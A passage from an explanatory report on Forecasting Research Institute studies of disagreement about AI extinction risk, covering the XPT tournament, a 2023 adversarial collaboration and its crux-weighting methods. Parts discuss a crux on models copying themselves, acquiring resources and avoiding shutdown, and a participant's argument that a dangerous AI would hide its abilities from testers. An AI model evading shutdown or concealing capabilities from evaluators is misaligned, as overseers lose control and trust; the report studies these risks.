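Damien Laird, another participant, had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread with replies hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up a chat server and arrange calls to explore the disagreements, though he recognised that calls would have been harder for FRI to organise and analyse. McCluskey also disliked the website, which made participants search many pages for new comments and often hid people's forecasts from their teammates because they had entered something in the wrong order.

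Misunderstandings are easier to clear up in conversation than in writing. A speaker can notice the confusion at once and try another example, while a writer may spend an hour answering an objection that nobody meant to make. Karger also regretted leaving the debates unguided. He thought a facilitator could have noticed when two people were stuck and helped them work out why they disagreed.

One participant felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and thought teams of about three to five people would have been more engaging. The 2025 article by Karger and colleagues, in passages that *Deep Analysis* quotes, instead considers more anonymity as a remedy. It compares the XPT with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, learn from a coordinator what the others answered and why, and then revise their answers. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after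 the first stage. The article suggests that people change their minds more easily in private, because they have no public position to defend and less fear of looking weak or confused.

The two proposals are compatible, since participants could talk to teammates they know and then submit their forecasts secretly. But secret forecasts would stop teammates from asking why someone had changed a forecast, and such questions help good arguments spread.

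Team loyalty may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Superforecasters and experts had spent weeks in separate teams before FRI merged them, and a commenter on FRI's announcement wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". But the experts halved their forecast, and loyalty should have made them stubborn too.

Pressure to conform fits this difference better. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one on the question of AI extinction, and McCluskey suspected that this created mild peer pressure against the experts' position. He also thought that reciprocal scoring rewarded forecasts close to other people's median, and that this might encourage groupthink. FRI did not pay people to move their own forecasts towards the middle, but anyone who understood the rules as he did could still have moved theirs. Both kinds of pressure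 would bring the groups closer together without persuasion, which makes the remaining eightfold ratio more striking.

### Whether the advocates were good enough

McCluskey suspected that superforecasters were more persuasive than experts because they had more practice turning general knowledge into probabilities. An expert might describe in detail how AI could escape control without explaining why the probability of extinction should be 3% rather than 0.3%.

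The advocates of high forecasts also had to make their case before ChatGPT appeared, when many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype. McCluskey admitted that he was unprepared for this view. He had spent so long among people worried about AI that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people could think this way.

McCluskey had the most success when he answered a specific doubt. One participant believed that nobody had any idea how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the participant came to think that the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey thought the same person probably had other doubts that never came up, and resolving one of several doubts may not change a forecast much.

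Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in his essay "The Extinction Tournament" that many participants had probably not encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. A reader objected that a ten-year-old could understand the standard examples, and thought the superforecasters had understood the idea and found it implausible.

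The basic idea is simple, but to judge how likely it is, a forecaster also needs to know how developers train AI systems, how well their safety methods work and what the best objections are. The skeptical participant thought the advocates had not dealt with serious criticisms of their case. Better-informed advocates might have persuaded more superforecasters, or they might have started with lower forecasts because they knew the objections.

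### Forecasts that depend on how FRI asks

Some of the gap may have had little to do with arguments about AI. The Unjournal's reviewers asked whether participants had anchored on the earlier forecasts FRI displayed with its questions, starting from those numbers and adjusting too little.

FRI's survey of the public shows how large such effects can be. Several hundred people gave a median 2% chance of AI extinction by 2100. After FRI showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. This was a 600,000-fold drop, compared with a twofold drop in the AI experts' forecast after four months of discussion.

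Most members of the public evidently had no firm number in mind. When FRI repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

The XPT participants were probably less easily swayed. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that most experts had already thought about the subject and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the same experiment on either group. If one person writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" and another writes 0.01%, an argument about AI will not remove the difference.

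### The search for confirmation

The organisers worried from the start about how slowly forecasters of existential risk learn whether they were right, an obstacle Karger and colleagues described in their 2022 paper. Someone who predicts that a government will fall by June finds out by June and may have to explain the mistake to teammates. Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts for 2100 until that year, when almost everyone who made them will be dead.

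Feedback doesn't always change minds either. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that people rarely revise their elaborate theories of human nature when their predictions fail. Even so, someone who expects to be scored has a reason to look for mistakes beforehand.

In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues' main explanation is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views when there was less risk of embarrassment. They would find the lack of persuasion more puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing faint clues about the distant future. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

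The believers' own forecasts could show this pattern even if the believers weren't searching for confirmation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. Karger himself pointed out in the podcast episode that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. A believer in explosive progress and a believer in slow progress could therefore give similar forecasts for two years ahead and very different ones for 2100.

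The believers' mistakes about other participants are harder to explain this way, because a correct theory of AI doesn't justify misjudging what other participants think. But a believer could have made these mistakes without avoiding evidence if most of her colleagues shared her worries. Learning that others were less worried could then have been a good reason to lower her own forecast, and may have contributed to the fall in the experts' median.

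### Were the superforecasters any more open-minded?

The evidence Karger and colleagues cite is about believers in AI risk, but superforecasters faced no more risk of embarrassment than experts did. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance will look right if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to correct her if it doesn't. An expert who gives it a 3% chance is almost as safe, since he also expects humanity to survive.

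Superforecasters could also find plenty of support for their own views. They had earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, when dramatic changes are usually rare, and AI had disappointed people's hopes for decades. McCluskey could not get many of them to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he disagreed. They may have been protecting a comfortable belief, or they may equally have made a sensible decision not to spend more time on a theory they considered weak.

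The superforecasters' drop from 0.5% to 0.38% is just as ambiguous. People who look only for confirmation can become more confident after hearing the other side, because they notice its mistakes and forget its good points. But an honest superforecaster might have started at 0.5% partly to allow for strong arguments she had not yet heard. If she then found the experts' best arguments weak, she was right to lower her forecast.

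The superforecasters who took part may have been unusually open to the experts' case. Karger recalled that three others had refused to join because they thought the experts were wrong and did not expect to enjoy the questions. If they had joined, the tournament would probably have shown even less persuasion.

In a fair test, FRI would check whether strong skeptics made the opposite mistakes to strong believers, by giving unusually low forecasts for 2100 but ordinary ones for 2024, and by underestimating how worried other people were. It would have to measure the differences as ratios, because a forecast already below 1% cannot go much lower in percentage points.

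The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This seems to favour the skeptics, since it may mean that they listened more carefully. But superforecasters made up more than half of the participants and mostly gave low forecasts, so a skeptic would often have predicted correctly just by assuming that others agreed with her.

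In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the questions whose answers were known by then and found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Neither side could therefore justify its firmness by pointing to a better record on those questions.

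## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and its search for deciding questions

Many XPT participants had complained of too many questions and too little conversation. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up in which 22 people discussed one subject, with regular video calls. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their own. FRI also wanted to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Nearly all of these questions had to have an answer by 2030.

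### Eight weeks on one subject

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 11 skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they looked for 11 people who would probably put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10% and could discuss it constructively. Several people in the concerned group also had strong public records on short-term forecasts.

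The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on why advanced AI could make this century decisive. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The extra preparation explains part of that difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

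Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view and then suggest possible cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Between calls, the groups argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

The participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into precise questions and collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. Four questions, some revised from the ten-minute questions, received about an hour's work from each participant.

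For each crux, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of an AI existential catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the crux did not happen. Suppose Alice puts the overall risk at 20%, gives a crux a 35% chance, and would put the risk at 28% if it happened. The possibility that it happens contributes 9.8 percentage points (35% × 28%) to her 20% total. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% chance that it doesn't happen, so her risk in that case is 15.7% (10.2% ÷ 65%).

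The same arithmetic shows when a person's forecasts are inconsistent. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% can't also give a crux a 10% chance of happening and put the risk at 50% if it does, because that would make the total risk at least 5%. Only six of 647 cases had an inconsistency like this that the participant did not fix when asked.

### Small movements, mostly for outside reasons

| Chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
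|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Each group's median moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value. The gap between them shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, and the ratio from 250 to about 170. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so this is weak evidence that they became more worried as a group.

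None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts. Of the six who lowered them, three cited the political reaction to AI, which had little to do with what the skeptics told them. A fourth reexamined how often the arrival of modern humans led to the extinction of other human species, and found that it did so less often than expected. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to a different kind of disaster, in which AI takes control but people survive.

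Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their reasons varied. One had reread the definition and realised that a collapse before 2100 would count if it led to extinction later. Another had begun to worry about a period in which AI was still gaining control over people. A third doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. The most worried skeptic raised their forecast after discussing the theory that AI would seek power, then lowered it because new regulation seemed likely to slow the open research behind recent progress.

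Adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses from scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% described the matter as complicated. But scientists in these collaborations usually run a study together, which gives them new results. FRI's participants mostly had arguments to respond to, and the evidence they agreed to look for may not arrive until 2030.

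### Each side could state the other's case

FRI also tested Scott Alexander's idea that unfamiliarity with the arguments explained much of the disagreement. At the end of the project, it asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. For the other side's arguments, concerned participants named the many steps extinction would require and the difficulty of killing everyone, while skeptics named the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry.

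There were a few mismatches. The concerned group's main summary of the skeptics' case leaves out two themes that Rosenberg and colleagues list in the skeptics' own version: that 2100 is too soon, and that nobody has shown that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. Elsewhere they identify timing and dangerous goals as two of the main sources of the whole disagreement, so the concerned group may have understood the skeptics least well on the points that mattered most. The skeptics credited their opponents with an argument the opponents rarely used, that society should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

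Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people on both sides still thought the others had misunderstood them.

Being able to list an opponent's arguments is also a fairly low standard. In one call, Wesley, from the concerned group, heard Blake admit doubts about whether good safeguards would arrive in time, and could not see how anyone with those doubts could put the risk near one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for developments nobody had imagined, and Blake thought this might be fair. It took them most of an hour to reach that point. More calls like this might have improved the participants' understanding, but ignorance of the other side's case is no longer a good explanation for a gap this large.

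### How FRI measured the importance of a question

FRI weighted each possible change of mind by its probability, so an alarming but unlikely event could be a poor crux. A skeptic might say that an AI attack killing 100,000 people would transform her view, but if she gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance, she does not expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. FRI based it on the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. VOI is the average improvement in her score that she expects from knowing the answer:

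VOI = chance of yes × D(risk if yes, risk now) + chance of no × D(risk if no, risk now)

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

D is the gain in average score from replacing the old forecast q with the better-informed forecast p. Alice would go from 20% to 28% after a yes, for a D of about 0.0080, or to 15.7% after a no, for a D of about 0.0027. Weighting these by the 35% chance of a yes and the 65% chance of a no gives a VOI of 0.0045.

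If an infallible oracle told Alice whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, her VOI would be 0.217, the maximum possible. Her crux has a VOI of about 2% of that, which is close to the typical value of the concerned group's better questions. FRI used logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, and a measure based on percentage points would give almost no weight to changes in the skeptics' forecasts.

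The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. It measures how much closer together they should expect to be once they know the answer. FRI calculated the disagreement between two forecasts, p and q, in a way that is equivalent to:

disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The first bracket is the gap in probability, and the second is close to a ratio. VOD is the pair's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after the question is answered. It is positive if the answer is expected to narrow their disagreement and negative if it is expected to widen it.

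### The best crux, worked through

The question that did most to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, one of two versions of this question was the best available crux.

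Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair whose VOD was in the middle, Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Disagreement on FRI's log measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The next step is to estimate how likely each row is. Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. FRI converted both to odds, multiplied them, took the square root and converted the result back to a probability, which gives 22.2%.

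The expected gap in percentage points is then easy to calculate:

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The answer should therefore bring Blake and Yael about one point closer, to an expected gap of 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.2 points or 5.35%. That percentage is correct for the log measure, which falls from 0.493 to about 0.466. The 21.48 comes from applying it to the original gap of 22.7 points, which should shrink by only about 4.6%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

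That one point of expected convergence depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. If the alarming result has a 31.5% chance, as Yael forecasts, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. If her forecasts are consistent, the average of her possible future estimates must equal her present one, and Blake's estimate barely moves either way, so the expected gap doesn't change. If the chance is 15%, as Blake forecasts, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. All of the expected convergence therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's forecast.

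Bad news would make both Yael and Blake more worried and widen the gap between their estimates in percentage points. Good news would narrow it, mainly because Yael's estimate would fall while Blake's hardly moved. But even if nobody finds these abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop only from 25% to 22.8%.

The effect varied a lot between pairs. For Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, who was concerned, the answer would remove about 23% of the disagreement on the log measure. Two other skeptics, Gus and Kim, would raise their forecasts to 5%, from 0.5% and 0.02% respectively. Kim thought a self-copying AI virus would be "an incredibly scary thing", because one mistake or one malicious person might be enough to release it.

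Ume, from the concerned group, would move the other way, from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to escape would be unlikely to reveal its abilities to the people testing it, so a system that did reveal them was probably on humanity's side. This argument relies heavily on the system being either trustworthy or a good strategist, and a dangerous system might be neither.

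The median skeptic gave METR a 1% chance of finding the three abilities, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. The skeptics therefore expected to learn little from the answer. Their VOI was about 120 times as high when FRI recalculated it with the concerned group's probabilities, so the concerned group expected the skeptics to learn far more than the skeptics themselves expected. The concerned group's own VOI instead fell by almost half when FRI used the skeptics' probabilities.

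### Why a very low forecast leaves little room to rise

Yael's case is an example of the general rule that a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If she expects to be more worried on average next year, she should already be more worried now.

This means that someone whose forecast is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to her estimate ever reaching 1%. At exactly 10%, those futures contribute 10% × 1% = 0.1%, which equals her whole forecast and leaves zero risk in every other future. A higher chance would contradict her forecast. The limit applies even if her estimate later falls, because she can stop the calculation when it first reaches 1%.

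One skeptic discovered this rule during a call. The skeptic had started at one in 100 million, and guessed there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. The current forecast then seemed obviously too low. The skeptic raised it to one in 10 million, and later to one in a million.

The limit is very different for a concerned participant at 25%, who can consistently expect a three-in-four chance of falling to 2%, as long as the remaining quarter of futures contains nearly all the danger. Concerned participants can therefore expect large changes of mind much more easily than skeptics can. This helps explain why FRI found no question that most skeptics expected to alarm them, and it means that the skeptics' small expected updates are not in themselves a sign of stubbornness.

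The rule doesn't show whether 0.1% was a sensible starting forecast. It also limits only how people can expect their own forecasts to change, so a concerned participant who thinks the skeptics are badly wrong can reasonably expect events to make the skeptics more worried.

### Each side trusted its own people

The table gives the median answers to some of the main questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

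| By 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Skeptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters put AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
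| Major powers declare war and fight for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% / 24% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 24% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The skeptics' question concerned the XPT superforecasters, while the concerned group's was about five well-known AI alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah).

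There is a more sensible explanation for this than simple loyalty. If a careful forecaster hears in 2030 that many people whose judgement she trusts have become worried, she can infer that something worrying has happened, even if she can't yet guess what. Their new opinion reflects all the evidence of the intervening years, which no single event could do. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned this way.

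Both groups trusted the other side less than their own. The median concerned participant would learn something if the superforecasters became worried, but much less than if the alignment researchers changed their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their estimates at all. Gus said the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they could not convince Gus now, a later change in their opinion might not count for much either, depending on their reasons.

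The question about the researchers was the one most likely to widen the gap between the groups' forecasts. Riley, whose forecast was 30%, gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to almost 34% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast was practically zero, would not change it either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley and Claire expected their own forecasts to end up further apart.

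Questions about peers' future forecasts help predict opinion but do little to settle an argument. If the superforecasters' estimate reached 5% in 2030, a skeptic would still want to know what evidence had convinced them, and that evidence would be the crux.

### Growth and new abilities scarcely mattered

Six of FRI's questions had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI alone would write successful apps and academic review articles, whether the US government would require testing before release, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. Public arguments about AI often focus on how soon it will speed up the economy or master some difficult skill, which are the subjects of some of these questions.

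The growth question failed partly because 4% growth is not very unusual. One participant pointed out that the American economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000. The participants also disagreed about whether faster growth would mean that AI was becoming powerful or that people had learned to control it well enough to make money from it.

Questions about specific abilities had a different problem. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at most kinds of thinking by 2100, so an AI system that learned to write 10,000 lines of faultless code or assemble a complicated model car would confirm something they mostly agreed on. They disagreed about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and a coding test provides little evidence about that.

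The concerned group's most informative question was FRI's question about whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. It was about 9% as informative as an oracle's answer. The median concerned participant gave this growth a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Yet if it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four would not change.

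Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, show how this is possible. Vincent's forecast would be 60% if the growth happened and 14% if it didn't, because AI that could transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella's would be 1% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. FRI had excluded output from AI systems outside human control, so Stella took such growth as proof that people had already managed to control extremely powerful AI. Both arguments are reasonable, so even if economists settled their debate over whether explosive growth is coming, that would be unlikely to settle the argument about risk.

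FRI's rankings deserve only limited trust. When it resampled the 11 members of each group to simulate other possible groups, the top few questions stayed near the top, but most of the order below them was noise. People's answers also changed with the time they spent. FRI asked participants twice what they would forecast if two AI disasters happened in succession, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk at 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but at 17% after about an hour, which was below the group's starting forecast. Individual answers after the hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

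Participants may also be bad at predicting how they will react to events. The concerned group did not expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet the political reaction that spring had already led three of them to change theirs.

The search seems more successful when judged by each person's own best question. At least half of the skeptics had a question worth 9.5% or more of an oracle's answer, and at least half of the concerned participants had one worth 5.3% or more. But the true values are probably lower, because the highest of 37 rough estimates tends to be too high by chance.

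### Questions that build on each other

FRI asked about each crux separately, although several might happen together. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and is watching for two warning signs:

| What happens | Chance | Risk in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs appear | 10% | 40% |
| Only the first appears | 20% | 10% |
| Only the second appears | 20% | 10% |
| Neither appears | 50% | 4% |

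If FRI asked only about the first sign, she would correctly answer that it would raise her estimate to 20%. But that figure is an average. Her estimate would stay at 10% if only the first sign appeared and rise to 40% if both did. The 2023 project could not detect patterns like this, so although it found that no single question explained much of the disagreement, a combination of questions still might.

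Another FRI project addressed this problem more directly. From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). It asked the experts to build "conditional trees", which are simplified Bayesian networks where the probability of each event depends on what has happened before it. An expert might start with whether AI can do most of a researcher's job by 2030, then choose one follow-up question in case it can and another in case it can't.

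The organisers of the adversarial collaboration considered cruxes from these experts as well as from their own 22 participants. Trees have a practical limit, however, because ten yes-or-no questions can combine in 1,024 ways and no expert can give a thoughtful forecast for each. Whoever builds the tree therefore has to guess in advance which branches are worth following.

### What would count as an answer

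The exact wording of a crux can matter as much as the event it describes. The mathematics question requires an AI system to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. A panel at Open Philanthropy must agree that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that meets this test is enough, since the hypothesis is on both lists, but a partial solution to a Millennium Prize problem is not.

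This was one of only four questions on which the median skeptic gave a yes a higher probability than the median concerned participant did. A yes would also barely change the disagreement. The skeptics' median would be 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than if AI had failed.

The question about superforecasters can't have an official answer before 2030, because someone has to survey the XPT's superforecasters again that year. For the answer to be yes, their median forecast of extinction would have to reach 5%, about 13 times the 0.38% they gave in 2022. Surveys of other superforecasters, or questions about smaller catastrophes, may give some indication of the result but cannot decide it. If the 0.38% were one consistent person's forecast, that person should see at most a 7.6% chance of ever raising it to 5%. The skeptics' median forecast was a 5% chance that the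 superforecasters would reach the threshold, which is within that limit, but the concerned group's 30% makes sense only if the superforecasters have underestimated the danger.

For the answer to the METR question to be yes, an AI must show that it can copy itself, earn money and avoid shutdown, in real conditions or a close simulation. The third ability is hard to interpret. It might only mean starting a new copy whenever someone deletes the old one, which is fairly simple on an unguarded computer, or it might mean hiding inside well-protected data centres while their owners search for it, which would challenge a team of human engineers. James, a skeptic, warned that the answer could be yes "but only barely", and that people might respond by improving their defences.

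The question about a pause has similarly strict conditions, requiring enforced international agreements that stop research on new AI abilities for at least six months. Neither Anthropic's withholding of Mythos nor the US government's suspension of foreign access to two later models meets that standard. The concerned group estimated that such a pause would lower the risk to 9%. The skeptics' median would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

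Many of these questions can resolve yes on any day, but a no usually has to wait until 2030, so the early results will almost all be yes. The median concerned participant gave a higher chance of yes than the median skeptic on 30 of the 37 questions. An early count would therefore tend to make the concerned group look like the better forecasters, even if the skeptics were right about most of the questions.

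## What the two groups expect if there is no AI catastrophe

One participant in the 2023 project suggested asking everyone what AI would do over a much longer period than the cruxes covered, and FRI added a survey. The answers are the best evidence of what the skeptics and the concerned group expected if AI caused no disaster.

Rosenberg and colleagues divided the possibilities for 2100 into eleven mutually exclusive outcomes. AI would count as "powerful" once more than 60% of a standing panel of American economists agreed that it outperformed people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. Participants had to assume that nothing except AI would cause human extinction.

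Four of the outcomes differ mainly in how happy people are. FRI measured this by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. For 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. Finland ranked first at about 7.8, so in a world with a median above 8, the typical country would be happier than Finland was.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
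|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI is in wide use and well-being is above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI is in wide use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
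| Powerful AI is in wide use and well-being is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI is in wide use and well-being is below 4, mainly because of misaligned AI, accidents or side effects | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI exists but does not come into wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Something else | 1% | 4% |
| Sum of the medians | 78% | 91.5% |

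The medians were calculated separately for each outcome, so they don't have to add up to 100%, and the skeptics' medians total 78%. Five skeptics and two concerned participants gave no forecast for "something else", and FRI discarded one skeptic's answers on the four well-being outcomes after correcting a mistake in the questions. Each group also had only 11 people, so the figures are rough estimates of how likely each group considered each outcome.

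The two groups nearly agreed on whether anyone would develop powerful AI, but disagreed more about whether it would then spread. The skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that it would exist without coming into wide use, perhaps because it cost too much or because people jointly decided against it, while the concerned group gave this only 4%. Together with the chance that nobody develops it, the skeptics' median forecasts add up to about a 30% chance that powerful AI will be absent or rare, compared with 16% for the concerned group.

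### Who expected the better future

The concerned group considered a world with well-being above 8 almost three times as likely as the skeptics did. The contrast is sharper among futures where powerful AI is in wide use and has neither caused extinction nor halved the population. Based on median forecasts, the concerned group expected well-being above 8 in about 75% of those futures, and the skeptics expected it in 30%.

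People who expect AI to transform the world have reason to predict either a terrible result or a wonderful one, depending on whether humans keep control of it, while those who expect a more limited technology have less reason to predict either. The skeptics considered well-being between 4 and 8 the most likely outcome, and the typical country is already in that range.

More recent forecasts give some support to the skeptics' modest expectations for happiness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI advances quickly, the LEAP panel expects gains including more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and ten more years of life expectancy, but no comparable gain in happiness.

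In an earlier LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But 68.4% of the experts and 50.9% of the superforecasters thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A forecast for one country over 20 years is weak evidence about the whole world in 2100, but this survey also suggests that people can expect large material benefits without expecting everyone to become much happier.

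The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example by creating a global surveillance state. They gave this a 4% chance, and at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave it a lower chance. The concerned participants may have thought that AI powerful enough to support such a state would probably escape its rulers' control.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), LEAP's experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would not necessarily count as misery in the 2023 survey. People in authoritarian countries can rate their lives well above 4, and because FRI used the median country's score, life could get much worse in a few very populous countries without changing it.

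The survey also had no separate category for a future in which AI takes control and people survive. One concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and suggested, for example, that an AI might preserve humans for the sake of trade with distant aliens. If those humans rated their lives at 9, this future would count among the best outcomes, although many people would consider the permanent loss of human control a catastrophe.

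The 2023 survey also had no category for an AI disaster that killed a fifth of humanity. The XPT would count such a disaster as an AI catastrophe, but in the survey it could fall under well-being between 4 and 8. Some of the futures that look acceptable in the table would therefore not count as catastrophe-free in the tournament.

### The skeptics' middle worlds

FRI's researchers read the skeptics' written explanations and held three follow-up calls with members of the group to find out what they expected instead of extinction. Several of the futures the skeptics described were neither disasters nor utopias.

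In one scenario, AI remains a tool. It answers questions and does tasks but has no lasting aims of its own, and it changes the world about as much as the internet did. This was a common view of AI in 2022 and 2023, but forecasters have since raised their expectations. LEAP asks its members how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade", a level that includes credit cards. By the spring of 2026, they most often chose "the technology of the century", the level of electricity. The higher forecasts make a small effect on society seem less likely, but they do not show that AI will acquire aims, since electricity is also a tool.

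Other skeptics expected AI to act independently but to do mostly good, either because it would share human values or because people and other AIs would keep it in check. Blake imagined an AI that wanted only to do mathematics endlessly in a quiet place with a few solar panels. He did not think this especially likely, but mentioned it because he thought the concerned group found it much easier to imagine harmful aims than harmless ones.

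Some expected people and AI to merge gradually. If people added AI to their minds over several generations, there might never be a date on which AI took over, and it might become unclear who counted as human. FRI's questions did not fit this scenario well, because a merged civilisation might count as a great success or as the end of humanity, depending on the definition.

In the worst of these futures, AI contributes to a war, an economic disaster or some other event that kills huge numbers of people. The survivors rebuild, then either control AI better or decide not to develop it again. The skeptics could expect such a collapse and still consistently give a very low forecast of existential catastrophe in the 2023 project, because a collapse had to last a million years to qualify. The same event would count as an AI catastrophe in the XPT if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within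 five years.

### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

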